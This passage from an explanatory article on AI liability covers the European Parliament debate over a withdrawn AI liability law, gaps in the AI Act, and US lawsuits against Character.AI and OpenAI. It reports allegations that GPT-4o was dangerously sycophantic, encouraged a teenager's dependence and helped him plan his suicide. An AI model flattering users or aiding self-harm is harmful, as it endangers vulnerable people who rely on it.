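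The European Parliament split over the issue in a debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants the law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the recent changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

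The phone charger comparison is less persuasive now than it would have been in 2022, because from 9 December a company whose AI system injures someone will face much the same liability as a charger manufacturer. But Kokalari's reply answers only part of the complaint. The AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities punish those that break them, but it doesn't give people who are harmed a right to compensation. The product rules don't give that right to everyone either, and a rejected job applicant, for example, can't claim under them.

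They also may not cover harm from a model that a company is still testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about who is responsible before commercial deployment. A more modest law for shared models could specify whether a contributor's data or update is a component. That would help hospitals buy the right insurance, even if they disliked the rule.

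### Lawsuits in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case is unlikely to produce a final ruling on this question.

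The best-known lawsuit about GPT-4o is Raine v. OpenAI, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide filed in California in August 2025. They allege that the model encouraged their son's dependence on it and helped him plan his death. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT.

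The sycophantic update described earlier can't have caused the death in this case, because the teenager died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released it. The alleged cause is how OpenAI designed the model and changed its rules, not what the model learned from other users' ratings. Seven more lawsuits, filed in California in November 2025, accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o even though it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of them are over suicides. By the end of 2025, no jury had heard any of these cases.

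If a plaintiff blamed the April update for an injury, OpenAI's published account of its mistakes would be useful evidence. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the update caused the injury, and OpenAI's public acceptance of responsibility for the update is not an admission that it owes anyone compensation.
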